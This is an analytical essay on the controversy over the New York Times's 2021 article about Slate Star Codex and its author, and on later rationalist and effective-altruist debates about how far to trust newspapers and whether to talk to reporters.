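Metz's main claim was that Slate Star Codex was "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". He argued that this psyche was worth understanding because technology companies' decisions eventually affect millions of people, and because the industry was deciding what would be off limits for everyone. He named Paul Graham and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, among the blog's readers. He also reported on emails involving Srinivasan and Curtis Yarvin, a writer in the neoreactionary movement, which opposes democracy. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) took its headline from those emails.

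Metz also wrote that the previous summer, on the morning after Alexander deleted the blog, he and his editor woke to "a torrent of online abuse", and that the blog's readers shared his address and phone number on Twitter. His first-hand account is more specific than the accusations about Tam that effective altruists later argued over.

An investor's proposal to set a mob on reporters is newsworthy. Boing Boing thought the article had a serious thesis, that powerful people in technology were in league with the far right. But it called the article "a mess" because Metz had attached the thesis to a tenuous story about a psychiatrist's blog and lost sight of both. The economics blogger Noah Smith went further in his Noahpinion post *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, arguing that the thesis itself rested on a mistaken stereotype of the industry as full of right-wingers.

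Critics also disagreed about the blog's influence. Greer thought rationalists had far less influence in Silicon Valley than Times readers would now imagine. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, objected that Metz had looked for the blog's influence in too few places. The columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read it, and David Brooks had quoted it in the Times. Yglesias summed up the article as a bad syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley read Alexander, Alexander has written things about race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. The premises are true enough, but the conclusion does not follow, because people read writers they disagree with.

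AI risk was a side issue in the article. Metz described Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". He also wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, founders of the AI company DeepMind, shared the rationalists' belief that AI "could end up turning against humanity" and therefore felt they were among the only people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson said this made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. He also thought readers would have judged Yudkowsky differently if Metz had mentioned that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credited him with a central role in the AI safety movement.

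Aaronson was right about Russell, since a reader who learns only that Yudkowsky lacks credentials has no reason to take his warnings seriously. But he was too hard on the passage about DeepMind. People who think a technology might turn on humanity and build it anyway should explain why, and a reporter should notice that. The passage's weakness is the phrase "turning against humanity", which suggests a hostile machine, when the argument was about an indifferent one, as Frank had explained in Harper's six years earlier.

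Greer would have liked the article to be much tougher on the rationalists' AI work. He wrote in a footnote that, if he wanted to criticise the rationalists, he would concentrate on their constant appeals for money to stop "Skynet", which looked to him like a grift. He thought the AI project was so far outside the Times's usual story that the paper had not even noticed it. He exaggerated, since Metz did mention the fear of AI, but he was right that it got relatively little attention. Metz was suspicious mostly about race, gender and political friendships, and he neither properly explained nor properly challenged the rationalists' best-known cause.

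### Two sentences on Charles Murray

The most disputed passage is two sentences long. In the first, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" in one post with the political scientist Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* suggested that race and IQ were connected. In the second, he wrote that Alexander had elsewhere pointed out Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

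Both sentences are literally true. In his reply to the Times, Alexander reproduced the paragraph behind the first one, where he calls Murray the only public figure he can think of who shares his "southeast quadrant" of opinion. Both men doubted that a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky could learn to code, and both favoured a guaranteed basic income as the answer to poverty. The paragraph does not mention race. Alexander did not deny the second sentence either, and agreed that he had once noted Murray's "offensive views on race".

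Both sides in the dispute accept that readers of the two sentences together are likely to conclude that Alexander agrees with Murray about race. Alexander complained that the Times had heavily implied it, and called this "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood for a major newspaper". One of Metz's defenders on LessWrong wrote that any reasonably informed reader would know what Metz was accusing Alexander of thinking. But Metz gave his readers no evidence that Alexander agrees with Murray about race. The first post is about poverty, and the second reports Murray's opinion rather than Alexander's.

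Alexander's supporters slightly oversimplified the first post. Yglesias and Robby Soave, who wrote the Reason article, both said that Alexander was simply agreeing with Murray about a basic income. But in the same paragraph of the post, Alexander says that neither he nor Murray would "reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that heredity explains some of them. Aaronson called this position "hereditarian leftism", meaning that people differ in inherited ability and the state should therefore support those who lose out. The position is not a claim about race, but it is closer to the subject of *The Bell Curve*, which is largely about intelligence and social class, than Alexander's word "unrelated" suggests.

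When ZMD (Zack Davis) raised the objection with Metz in March 2024, Metz agreed that a person can quote a writer on one subject without sharing all his views. He then said, "It's also true that what I wrote was true." According to Metz, Alexander and his community often discussed race and IQ, and did a lot of "dancing around those areas" in print and elsewhere. He said that the story was based on a great deal of reporting, and that such reporting does not always make it into an article. He also found it ironic that people who believed in discussing everything thought he should not have discussed this.

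Davis granted the irony, but it does not answer his objection that the cited post does not support the implication. Metz could still have raised the subject by writing that people who knew Alexander said he took genetic explanations of racial differences seriously, if they had told him that. Alexander could then have confirmed or denied it, whereas an implication made from two true sentences is very hard to deny without sounding evasive.

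A LessWrong commenter later suggested how the passage might have read if Alexander and Metz had stayed in contact. The commenter kept both of Metz's sentences and added one between them, in which Alexander says he was agreeing only with Murray's view on poverty, not his views on race. The commenter admitted that some readers would still think badly of Alexander, because they distrust anyone who cites Murray, but they would at least know what the first post was about.

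The longer version is clearly fairer, and it shows how weak the original was. Once readers know that the agreement was about poverty, there is little reason to mention *The Bell Curve*. Another commenter replied that Metz would never have printed the extra sentence, because it would have spoiled his point.

Metz's defenders on LessWrong argued instead that the implication was true. A few days after the article appeared, someone published a private email that Alexander had apparently sent years earlier. One reader treated it as proof that Alexander agreed with Murray about race and IQ, and said that many people had already known this. On this view, Metz had learned the truth from people he could not quote, then illustrated it with a weak citation. The citation was embarrassing but only "a minor sin", because a Times reader who trusted the paper would have ended up with a correct belief.

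Others thought the email showed much less. It did not define the ideas it discussed, and one reader thought Alexander was deferring in private to what he took to be expert opinion. The writer Will Wilkinson, one of the three people Greer counted on the paper's side, concluded instead from the email that Alexander found a good deal worthwhile in neoreactionary thought.

Alexander returned to the subject the same week, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review The Cult of Smart*, because readers had written to say that his first reply was cowardly. He had shown that Metz's quotation was not about *The Bell Curve*, but he had not said what he thought of the book. He now said that he had never read it, then admitted that this answer was "kind of cowardly too", since he had read papers and articles making what he assumed was the same case. He then discussed what experts believed, without taking a position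 himself. Earlier in the review he had argued that even if a gap in IQ between races were entirely genetic, it would have no bearing on the need for racial equality.

Alexander does not deny here that some average differences between groups are partly genetic, and a reader who defended him at length on LessWrong thought it plausible to infer that he believes they are. But his position is also not that of *The Bell Curve*. The article left out his uncertainty and his insistence on equal treatment, which would matter a great deal to most people deciding what to think of him.

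Readers on LessWrong also argued about whether the truth of an implication excuses the way a reporter conveys it. One compared the passage to telling people in the seventeenth century that a philosopher had aligned himself with Spinoza, which could ruin him even if it was true. Someone replied that, by this rule, nobody could report an important person's real views if enough people found them objectionable. That is a good reply to anyone who wanted Metz to stay silent, but it doesn't justify the evidence the article gave, because Times readers could not see the interviews or the email. They saw a post about poverty, and could have reached a true belief from it only by luck.

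Metz also had better material to use. Yglesias, who thought the link to Murray was wrong, said it was not hard to find Alexander expressing "genuinely controversial views about race", and gave an example from a post urging people to donate a tenth of their income to charity. For the sake of argument, Alexander supposed that the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter, with five million participants, would by itself stop the police from ever harming another unarmed black person. He calculated that saving 100 lives a year for 20 years would save 2,000 people, or 1/2,500 of a life per participant, and that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation would do as much. Many Times readers would have found this argument offensive, but Alexander did make it, and it would have told them more about his politics than the link to Murray did.

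### Feminists, Google and Peter Thiel

Metz wrote that Alexander had described some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. The line came from a 2014 post. Alexander replied that he supported gender equality and had meant a particular group who, he believed, had bullied people until they were traumatised and suicidal. Hostile writers had used the line so often that by 2017 he had crossed it out and asked people to stop taking it out of context. Metz discovered the blog after that, so he must have seen the crossed-out version.

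The word "some" makes Metz's sentence accurate, and a journalist can still quote words that a writer has struck out. But the strikethrough was part of the post that Metz read. He could have explained in a few more words that Alexander wrote the comparison in anger and later struck it out, and readers would have formed a different opinion of Alexander.

The passage on women in technology is worse because it seems to contain an actual mistake. Metz compared a post called "Gender Imbalances Are Mostly Not Due To Offensive Attitudes" with a memo that a Google employee, James Damore, had written the same week. According to Metz, the memo blamed the low number of women in technical jobs on "biological differences, not anything else", and Google later fired Damore over it. Metz added that one of the blog's readers had noticed the similarity on Reddit. Soave pointed out that Damore had qualified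 his claims throughout, with phrases such as "may in part explain". Metz had therefore exaggerated the memo's claims, then used a stranger's remark to link Alexander to the exaggerated version.

Alexander replied that he had repeatedly cited studies suggesting that girls lose interest in computing by high school, where about 80% of computer science students are boys, and that big technology companies merely have the same ratio. He quoted his earlier statement that his research suggested "no average gender difference in ability", and said that the Times had praised the same studies. This answers the suggestion that he thought women were worse at the work, but the post could still offend people, and Yglesias explained why. He said that everyone in the progressive circles he knew accepted that men and women differ on average, but they would think it rude to interrupt a conversation about sexism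 with a study of personality differences. Rationalists deliberately ignore that kind of rule when they are trying to find out what is true.

Alexander's fourth and last complaint was that the article tried to link him with right-wing figures in Silicon Valley, such as Peter Thiel. He readily agreed that a link existed. He said that a friend of his knew Thiel, and that he himself had once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party, long before Donald Trump was in the news. He said he had never met the other right-wing figures in the article, though he had written a 30,000-word condemnation of one and received a sympathetic email about the Times affair from another. He added that he was a Democrat and had voted for Joe Biden.

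Wilkinson thought that the link to Thiel deserved more attention than this. Thiel had paid for the lawsuit that destroyed Gawker, a website that had published something about him that he wanted kept private. A journalist facing a furious campaign over another man's privacy would naturally think of that lawsuit. Thiel's conduct may well help explain why some investors joined the campaign, but we can infer little about Alexander from it unless he and Thiel were more closely connected than Alexander described.

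Metz also mentioned that Slate Star Codex had linked to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings on race had been taken up by white nationalists. Soave and Aaronson both said the link dated from a time when people knew Land mainly for his work on AI. Davis did not raise the Voldemort, Damore or Thiel passages in 2024, so Metz's only defence of them is his general statement that the story was true and had a lot of reporting behind it.

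### What Kelsey Piper told Metz

Kelsey Piper was a reporter at Vox and a rationalist. Metz wrote that he had promised her "rigor and fairness", but that she "felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair". He also wrote that she had told him he needed to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Metz's account made her look like a partisan who wanted the critics left out.

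Piper gave her own account when Davis contacted her for his article. She and Metz had been talking about whether Slate Star Codex was a "gateway" into right-wing extremism. She told Metz that she was not a fan of journalism that finds one person on each side and stops there, because a reporter's duty is to find out the truth. She suggested he could do that by looking at the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other groups, or traffic to right-wing websites.

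Metz stood by his version, saying that he had spoken to Piper on the phone, had checked everything with her before publication, and had heard her objection only after the article came out. Her statement to Davis does not address whether she approved the wording. If she did, she shares some of the blame for it, but the paraphrase is misleading either way. "Prove statistically" is recognisably what she suggested, but Metz left out the question she wanted him to test. That omission turns a sensible proposal for checking a factual claim into a strange demand for proof that one side of an argument is right.

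The claim about extremism was central to the article, which Aaronson summarised as saying rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He told Metz that rationalism could also lead people away from extremism, and that Alexander had persuaded some readers not to vote for Trump. Greer wrote that the blog's comment threads contained more feminists than neoreactionaries. None of this proves that the blog did more good than harm, but Piper's suggestion would have been a start towards finding out.

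### Why the article was so negative

Alexander gave two different explanations of the Times's reporting within a month. In January, before the article appeared, he wrote in *Still Alive* that he did not think the paper had planned a hit piece, at least at first. He said Metz had mostly interviewed sympathetic people and asked them sympathetic questions. About a week after Alexander deleted the blog, by his account, the paper began interviewing people who hated him and asking leading questions about bad things he might have done. His contacts in the news business told him that this need not be sinister, since reporters may just have wondered what he was hiding.

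By February he believed that the Times had misrepresented him in "retaliation" for his public protest. People he described as "in the know" had warned him that the paper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. He also suspected that Metz had been pressured into writing the article, and he asked readers not to cause Metz trouble.

The warning came true, but that is weak evidence of revenge, because the other explanations also make a negative article likely. Alexander had refused an interview and removed his work from the internet, and his readers had flooded the paper with complaints. Few people in that position could expect a friendly profile. Metz also now seems unlikely to have written it reluctantly, since he told Davis in 2024 that he had tried hard to give an accurate view and felt he had succeeded. Yglesias thought the article was terrible but found Alexander's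 theory too conspiratorial. Greer, equally critical of the article, called the talk of hit jobs silly. He quoted the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who said the people at the Times were "not thinking about Scott or the site at all".

Wilkinson had many friends among the blog's readers, and didn't find the article especially illuminating or objectionable. In his account, Metz had asked about an ordinary profile, only for the subject to delete his own website and strangers to pass Metz's address around, so Metz would naturally have wanted to know what was on the website. Wilkinson thought the passages about Murray, feminists and women in technology were just what a psychiatrist might not want his patients to connect with him, and that Metz therefore laid them out and let readers draw their own conclusions.

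Wilkinson's account fits the timing well, and it fits Metz's interview with Michael Vassar in August 2020, after the blog's deletion and six months before the article. A LessWrong reader who studied the transcript complained that Metz kept asking how people had met Thiel and showed little interest in anything else. But Alexander had publicly explained in June why he was deleting the blog, and in the sentence Aaronson singled out, Metz wrote only that "when I approached Siskind to discuss the blog, it vanished". Aaronson thought this wording would better suit a con man on the run. Wilkinson's account explains why Metz went looking for offensive posts, but it does not justify the way he quoted them.

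Some of the blog's defenders thought the article would have been better if Alexander had kept talking to Metz. Aaronson's experience counts against this. He listed 14 objections to the article and said he had already told Metz about each of them. The most striking omission was the rationalists' early warnings about the pandemic. Metz had told both Aaronson and Alexander that these warnings had drawn him to the story. Aaronson did not know which choices were Metz's and which were his editors'.

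Greer blamed the Times's habit of choosing its stories early. Every reporter has to reduce a complicated subject to a story of manageable size, but he thought the Times settled on the story unusually soon. He quoted a former editor who had arrived in 2004 and found reporters scrambling to match their work to what people there called "the narrative". Greer thought the narrative of the previous two years or so had been about the people and ideas that made American life more unequal by race and gender. A writer with those expectations, a tight deadline and a superficial knowledge of the community could produce such an article without malice. The deadline is the weakest part of this theory, since eight months passed between Metz's first interviews and publication.

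He also rejected the excuse that Metz had only been doing his job, arguing that most readers would forget the article within a week, but that for the rest of Alexander's life it could determine what people found when they searched for his name. Friedman took a position between Greer's and Soave's. He thought the article was designed to make Alexander look worse than Metz's evidence justified, but not as bad as possible, since Metz had included favourable material.

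The remaining explanation is that the Times had decided to be hard on technology companies in general. Yglesias said so on Twitter, and Piper supported him there in 2022. She later explained why on Patrick McKenzie's podcast, in the episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. Several people who had recently left the paper had told her that reporters were expected to hold technology companies to account and to look for things that needed it. She knew that former employees can be disgruntled, but she respected the judgment of most of these. She also said that some people still at the Times had told her they felt no such pressure and would be outraged if they did. She concluded that the understanding existed "in some departments, in some contexts".

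Piper's evidence is second-hand, and Metz's paraphrase had given her a reason to think badly of the paper. McKenzie, who readily agreed with her, had once worked in Stripe's communications department. Even if they are right, such a policy does not explain why Metz set out in June 2020 to write a mostly friendly article. It might explain why, after that article fell through, the paper went on to present a psychiatrist who had never worked in technology as a guide to how Silicon Valley thinks.

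## After 2021: how far to trust reporters, and whether to talk to them

Most of the rationalists who thought the Times had treated Alexander unfairly agreed that its article contained few false statements. This raised the question of how far to trust the rest of the newspaper, since checking an article's facts is not enough to tell whether it is misleading. It also left people unsure how to respond when other reporters called. Over the next five years, rationalists and effective altruists wrote a great deal about both problems, and many were more willing to believe newspapers than to talk to them.

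### How far to believe a newspaper

Alexander had better reason than most to distrust the press, but the theory he set out in *Bounded Distrust* (January 2022) is fairly generous to it. He imagines a liberal at an airport who thinks Fox News is a terrible source. Fox, on the television at the gate, reports that a gunman has just shot twenty people in Yankee Stadium, and shows live footage of a screaming crowd. The liberal believes the report, and Alexander thinks he is right to. If Fox then says that the police have arrested a Saudi immigrant, and shows the police saying so, Alexander thinks the liberal should believe that too, even though the story suits Fox's politics.

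Alexander's explanation is that biased news organisations still follow certain rules. A network that slants its coverage will draw complaints from its usual critics, but one that invented a massacre would cause a giant scandal and might have to close. A reader who knows roughly what the rules are can therefore learn a lot from a source they dislike. Rejecting everything the source reports may leave a reader unable to confirm basic facts about the world.

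Alexander applied the same reasoning to experts. Swedish researchers had faced misconduct proceedings after finding that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes, and he thought the authorities were punishing them for an unwelcome result. But he had never heard an expert say outright that the result was false. Climate scientists do say outright that people are warming the planet, and he took their saying so as good evidence that it is true. He admitted that this way of reading was "playing with fire". He wrote that for people who cannot work out the rules, it may be safer to distrust everyone than to believe everyone.

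In December 2022 he went further in a post called "The Media Very Rarely Lies". He argued that news organisations seldom make up facts, and mislead people mainly by reporting some true facts and leaving out others that would explain them. He thought this was true of the Times and even of Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy website. Readers sent him counterexamples, and he answered them a week later in "Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying". One was a Times report from before the invasion of Iraq about a defector who said he had worked on Saddam Hussein's secret weapons sites. The defector was probably lying, but he did exist and did make the claim, and government experts told the Times that his information seemed reliable.

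Alexander was mainly arguing against censorship. He said he was not trying to defend the press, which he agreed could be extremely deceptive. A censor could ban made-up claims without consulting his own opinions. But if bad sources mostly mislead by how they arrange true facts, someone has to decide which facts matter, and that person may be biased too.

Alexander was persuasive about how the press usually misleads people, and Metz's two sentences on Charles Murray are a good example. His claim that the media "very rarely" lies is harder to accept. He counted a report as true whenever somebody had made the claim in it, and by that standard a newspaper can print almost any falsehood if it finds someone to quote. His answer about Infowars was also weak. When readers reminded him of the $965 million defamation verdict over its claims that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax and the grieving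 parents were actors, he examined one article, headlined "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook". He pointed out that an FBI table did list no murders for the town, because state police had handled the case. But the FBI had not said that no one was killed, so the headline was false. The article also had nothing to do with the accusation against the parents.

The political writer Richard Hanania, by contrast, replied in *Why the Media is Honest and Good* that Alexander had given the press too little credit. He argued that the American press, despite its serious flaws, is among the most honest institutions there are.

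Zvi Mowshowitz, who had warned the Times in 2020 that it would make lasting enemies, thought Alexander was too trusting. *On Bounded Distrust* lists twelve points on which they agreed, including that institutions often suppress a fact without denying it, and that the lack of a direct denial is then strong evidence for it. But Mowshowitz thought Alexander's rules were out of date. He wrote that they were largely the real ones in 1995, and that a sensible person might still have believed in them in 2015. He thought that by 2022, after the pandemic, the penalty for breaking them was much smaller, and journalists cared more about whether a story fitted the accepted narrative than about whether it was physically true.

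He too would have believed Fox's report of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, and he examined why. The claim was specific and physical, and everyone would soon know if it was false. Fox also had live pictures, had no political reason to invent a mass shooting, and did not usually tell that sort of lie. If MSNBC had made the report without pictures, his confidence would have fallen to about 95%, because its politics gave it a motive to call something a mass shooting. He also doubted that a false report about a Saudi suspect would ruin Fox, since he expected the network to call it a mistake and most people to forget it within weeks. He disagreed that everybody knows where the limits are, because he was not sure himself.

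Mowshowitz did not measure the decline, and some of his readers doubted that it had happened. One thought that press coverage of science had been about this bad for as long as anyone could remember, and gave nuclear power as an example. Others argued about his account of official advice on face masks, which he said had gone from "masks don't work" to "masks work" within months. One reader checked what officials had said in March 2020. The Centers for Disease Control had said only that it did not recommend masks for healthy people. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had said that a mask "might even block a droplet" but was not perfect protection. Both statements would leave a casual listener thinking that masks were useless, though neither said so, which is what Alexander's theory predicts. Then someone else found a tweet in which the US Surgeon General did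 seem to say so. Evidently only some officials keep within the limits, and only some of the time, which is closer to Mowshowitz's view than to Alexander's.

Another LessWrong critic found a gap in both men's arguments. You cannot learn the rules without trusting somebody's account of them. A friend who assures you that a certain newspaper would never lie about a certain subject may be right, or may be on the newspaper's side.

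### Reading an article about Lincoln and Marx

Both men tested their methods on a Washington Post article that presented Abraham Lincoln as a friend of Karl Marx and an admirer of his theories. Alexander read it alongside a rebuttal, which found no evidence that Lincoln knew who Marx was.

A reader following their rules would first ignore the headline and subtitle, where the claim is boldest, because the reporter probably did not write them. Craig Silverman's study of online rumours, published by CJR (the Columbia Journalism Review), independently supports this. It found that many news organisations put a headline declaring a rumour true above an article that merely reports it.

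The next step is to read the body literally and ask what evidence each sentence offers. The Post's reporter wrote that it was "nearly guaranteed" that Lincoln regularly read Marx in the 1850s, because Lincoln read a newspaper to which Marx contributed. Mowshowitz remarked that by this reasoning he had read the columnist William Safire as a child, because he read the Times. The reporter also wrote that Marx had sent letters to Lincoln. This is true, but presidents get letters from thousands of people, and there is no sign that Lincoln read these. An American ambassador did tell Marx's organisation that Lincoln appreciated its support, but the message was a form letter, which Alexander compared to the emails in which Joe Biden thanks him for his support.

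Then the reader should look for what an article leaves out. A reporter who wanted to show that Lincoln was a socialist would have used the best quotations available. The quotations in the article praise labour and make sense as arguments against slavery. None of them proposes taking property from the rich, so Mowshowitz inferred that the reporter had nothing better.

Finally, readers can judge a claim partly by how many people would have checked it. The Lincoln article was a light historical feature, and hardly anyone noticed when a few writers objected to it. The Post also reported that Biden had won the 2020 election fairly. Every major institution in the country had examined that election, and specialists had said plainly that it was fair. A conservative can reasonably reject what the Post said about Lincoln's friends and still believe its report on the election.

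The reader is left with a few dull facts about a newspaper subscription and some post. That is a good result, but Alexander and Mowshowitz knew the answer beforehand. Mowshowitz thought the article's tone would have warned him even without the rebuttal. Alexander, commenting on a draft of Mowshowitz's reply, was not confident that he would have noticed enough without it. If Alexander, who invented the method, might have missed the problem, an ordinary reader skimming the paper probably would too.

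In 2025 a reporter who covered the AI industry told LessWrong readers that errors tend to collect in the passages that get the least scrutiny, such as a hurried explanation of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, readers can usually believe a report that a company fired someone or released something, but should be more careful with its explanation of how the technology works. The reporter considered such explanations unimportant to most readers. But the case for taking AI risk seriously consists largely of explanation, and a hurried paragraph can make a warning about machines that are indifferent to people sound like a warning about hostile ones.

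### The advice to refuse

A careful reader can partly allow for a slanted selection of facts, but a person quoted in the article cannot make every other reader do so. Someone can therefore consistently believe most of what newspapers report and still refuse to talk to their reporters.

Scott Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz with the article and had urged others to help too. Some agreed, others refused, and a few were livid that he had given a Times reporter their email addresses. On 13 February, the day the article appeared, he wrote on his blog (*Archive for February, 2021*) that he would talk even to Metz again. Two days later, after reading his commenters' arguments, he said he would not, at least until he understood how the article had come about. He thought that helping Metz again, even with a story about quantum computing, would reward "journalistic practices that are making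 the world worse". He said he would still talk to other journalists often.

Aaronson boycotted the reporter to withhold a reward, not to protect himself, since the article had barely mentioned him. This gives other reporters a reason to behave well only if he continues to reward those who do. As a LessWrong commenter later pointed out, journalists gain nothing by being trustworthy if sources treat them all as untrustworthy.

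Effective altruists were already cautious about the press, consistent with the movement's theory of how ideas lose their detail in the mass media. CEA had warned in a guide for its community that accepting an interview was "very risky" for anyone without training and practice. Ten groups or individuals had consulted it about press requests so far that year. It mostly advised people to prepare by finding out what the reporter had written before, choosing up to three points to make, and rehearsing them. CEA also said that most reporters were trying to do an important job. Some of the comments on the guide were much harsher. One commenter argued that financial troubles had made journalism one of the most dishonest professions in society, and concluded that people should usually avoid it.

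One piece of advice in that discussion, which media trainers also give, is to say what you do believe and never repeat the accusation. A person asked whether effective altruism is a cult will want to reply that it is not a cult, but the reporter may print the denial, and readers will remember the word "cult". The advice is sensible, but it doesn't come easily to people who have trained themselves to answer the question they were asked.

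In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's most important donors, and reporters began contacting people in the movement. CEA told the organisers of local groups to "politely decline". It explained that events would be in flux for at least a few weeks, interviews would be harder than usual, and it had no staff to spare for training people, though it suggested it might be able to help later. This was a temporary instruction for volunteers, most of whom knew nothing about FTX, and it shouldn't be treated as a general policy of refusing interviews.

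Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a broader rule that month, when someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how to respond to a reporter: "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters". He made an exception for reporters you know to have been accurate and fair about subjects you understand yourself. This is a reasonable cure for Gell-Mann amnesia, because readers then judge reporters only on subjects where they can check the reporting. He said that he almost always refused interviews. If a request seemed important, he offered to answer questions off the record, in case the reporter wanted knowledge rather than a quotation. Only one reporter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had ever accepted.

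Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the others had no interest in knowledge. But a reporter cannot print anything from an off-the-record conversation without finding a second source, so even a curious one might decline when on deadline. A refusal is at least as good a sign that a reporter is short of time as that they lack curiosity.

By 2024 some people objected to Metz in particular rather than to journalists in general. When Zack Davis (ZMD) met Metz at a protest in February, Davis told him that people in his circles advised against talking to journalists. After Davis mentioned the meeting to friends, several corrected him, saying that it made sense to talk to journalists but not to Metz, whom they called "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Davis interviewed Metz anyway in March.

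The comments on that interview show how easily the narrower warning turned back into the broader one. One reader wrote that Metz's answers proved what journalists are like. Another asked how he had got from Metz to journalists in general. The first replied that the Times accepts Metz's conduct and is influential enough to represent the profession. This is a poor argument, since the same readers thought The New Yorker had twice treated them fairly. Someone who had talked to Metz in 2020 was milder, calling the experience "frustrating and pointless" but not dangerous.

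### What can go wrong

The most detailed complaint about reporters came in 2024 from a LessWrong writer who had spoken to journalists about ten times and appeared in about five articles. He had two fairly vague memories of reporters badly mangling his quotations, and several more of misleading headlines. The apologies he got suggested to him that this happened all the time. He also thought reporters made sure they could defend each sentence but did not ask whether the whole article would help people understand the world better. He gave the example of stories about SpaceX rockets destroying bird habitat, which he said never mention that the journalists' own cats have probably killed more birds.

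This is Alexander's account of how the press misleads people, written as a grievance, and it also explains why telling only the truth does not keep a source safe. One commenter imagined a journalist with a political aim who ranks possible distortions by how much each would help, relative to the damage from getting caught, and uses every one above some threshold. Such a journalist might be accurate nine times out of ten and still mislead readers on the point that mattered most. The AI reporter answered that journalists mostly want a successful story rather than a political victory, and that their greatest fear is looking inaccurate. He conceded that coverage of data centres' water use had been one of the worst cases of journalists repeating one another's misleading claims.

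The writer's other grievance was about power. Journalists assume that a conversation is on the record, which he thought was the reverse of how decent people behave. He therefore asked at the start for everything to be off the record unless he later approved a particular quotation. Some journalists he respected refused. He had also asked two reporters to take responsibility for their headlines. One agreed and got a quotation, and the other did not.

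Several readers told him that he was asking the wrong person, since a reporter often has no say in the headline. Others defended the reporters' assumption about publishing. One wrote that journalists owe their first loyalty to readers, and that this is good for the public. Another pointed out that a right to approve quotations would have stopped Kelsey Piper from publishing her conversation with Bankman-Fried. Reporters' power to publish quotations without approval can make interviews unpleasant for honest researchers, but it also lets reporters quote dishonest people, and they cannot always tell in advance which kind of person they are interviewing.

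Some people worry most about how long the damage lasts. CEA's guide compared a friendly chat with a journalist to a speech to thousands or millions of people, which somebody will record and keep indefinitely. Alexander's experience was an obvious warning, although he never gave Metz an interview. A few warnings were far more speculative. One commenter on Davis's interview feared that reporters could learn secrets by watching a person's face as the subject changed, and that Davis was teaching Metz to impersonate somebody who cared about the truth. Another reader compared the 2024 interview with one from 2020 and saw no sign that Metz had learned anything.

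### The case for answering the phone

In November 2025 the AI reporter, who had been in the job for a little over a year, wrote two posts urging people in AI safety to talk to the press. He had read the earlier advice on LessWrong and found that it usually amounted to "Don't." His main argument was that when they refuse, the article still appears, and the reporter relies on whoever agreed to talk. For AI stories, those sources are often company publicists, or enthusiasts who want the technology to advance as fast as possible, and they are happy to make the safety community look bad. He thought people who dislike AI journalism could improve it by taking part.

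He also thought that one good quotation could change an article. In a CNN report on a suicide involving ChatGPT, an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that the companies were all "rushing as fast as they can to get stuff out." The quotation connected one death to the competition between AI companies, a connection the journalist might not have made alone. This is a fair example of a source's influence, but the influence was modest. The former employee was talking about haste, and readers would not have learned from the quotation that anyone feared human extinction.

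He said misquotation was rarer than people expected, and that they had "over-indexed on the Cade Metz incident", giving one memorable case too much weight. He added that they could look for experienced reporters who knew the subject, and that even an article that misquoted them might do more good than harm if their help had improved the rest of it. He gave employees of AI companies another reason to talk to reporters. Some of them justify their jobs by saying that they could expose wrongdoing if they saw it, and he thought they would find this much easier if they had called a journalist before.

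He advised settling the terms before saying anything. Because people disagree about what "off the record" and "on background" mean, he suggested asking instead how the article will identify the source and whether the reporter will quote or paraphrase. He warned that such an agreement covers only what the reporter publishes, so anyone who wants the conversation itself kept secret has to ask for that separately. Another user, who said he often talked to Metz but didn't think he was very good at his job, recommended recording the conversation and getting permission to publish the recording.

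The AI reporter was not a neutral judge, since reporters need sources and he was addressing the people he would most like to hear from. Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of what AI researchers expect, had less to gain. She has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists, and her policy is to talk to them as much as possible without much of an agenda. She can think of about two cases in which the coverage seemed unfair or unfriendly, though she may have forgotten some. She finds most journalists smart and sincere, and is impressed by how much they understand after a few days with a complicated subject. When The New Yorker called her "an oversharer" and described her chaotic preparations for a dinner party, she considered this accurate and didn't mind.

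Grace does not claim that her policy would work for other people, and she gives several reasons why it might not. Others may see a lie where she sees an imperfect summary, have more to hide, or mind an unkind article more. Journalists may cooperate with her because they are asking about a survey, because they like her, or because she doesn't treat them as enemies. If the last explanation is right, caution causes some of the hostility it is meant to prevent. She can't test this, since she has always behaved this way. Alexander's case is also inconclusive. His readers panicked while Metz was still describing a friendly article, but Aaronson was as open as Grace and still disliked the result.

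### An invented calculation

Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities that nobody has measured. As a made-up example of how they interact, suppose that an interview has a 5% chance of going badly, with a loss of 20 units, and a 95% chance of going well, with a gain of 1. The expected loss is 1.0 (5% of 20) and the expected gain is 0.95 (95% of 1), so refusing is slightly better.

Now suppose the reporter will write a damaging article anyway, and half of the harm would occur even without the interview. The interview can then add only 10 units of harm, and the expected loss falls to 0.5. The gain is still 0.95, so talking is the better choice. The two options would tie if just one of the 20 units would occur anyway.

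The gain has to be discounted in the same way. If an equally knowledgeable colleague would take the call instead, half the benefit might come without you, which leaves a gain of 0.475. When half of both the loss and the gain would come anyway, refusing is again the better choice, because the remaining loss of 0.5 is larger than the remaining gain. The decision therefore depends heavily on why the reporter is calling. The subject of an article usually cannot prevent it by keeping quiet, and may be the only person who can correct it. One expert among many can decline with little harm, unless the reporter would call a company publicist next.

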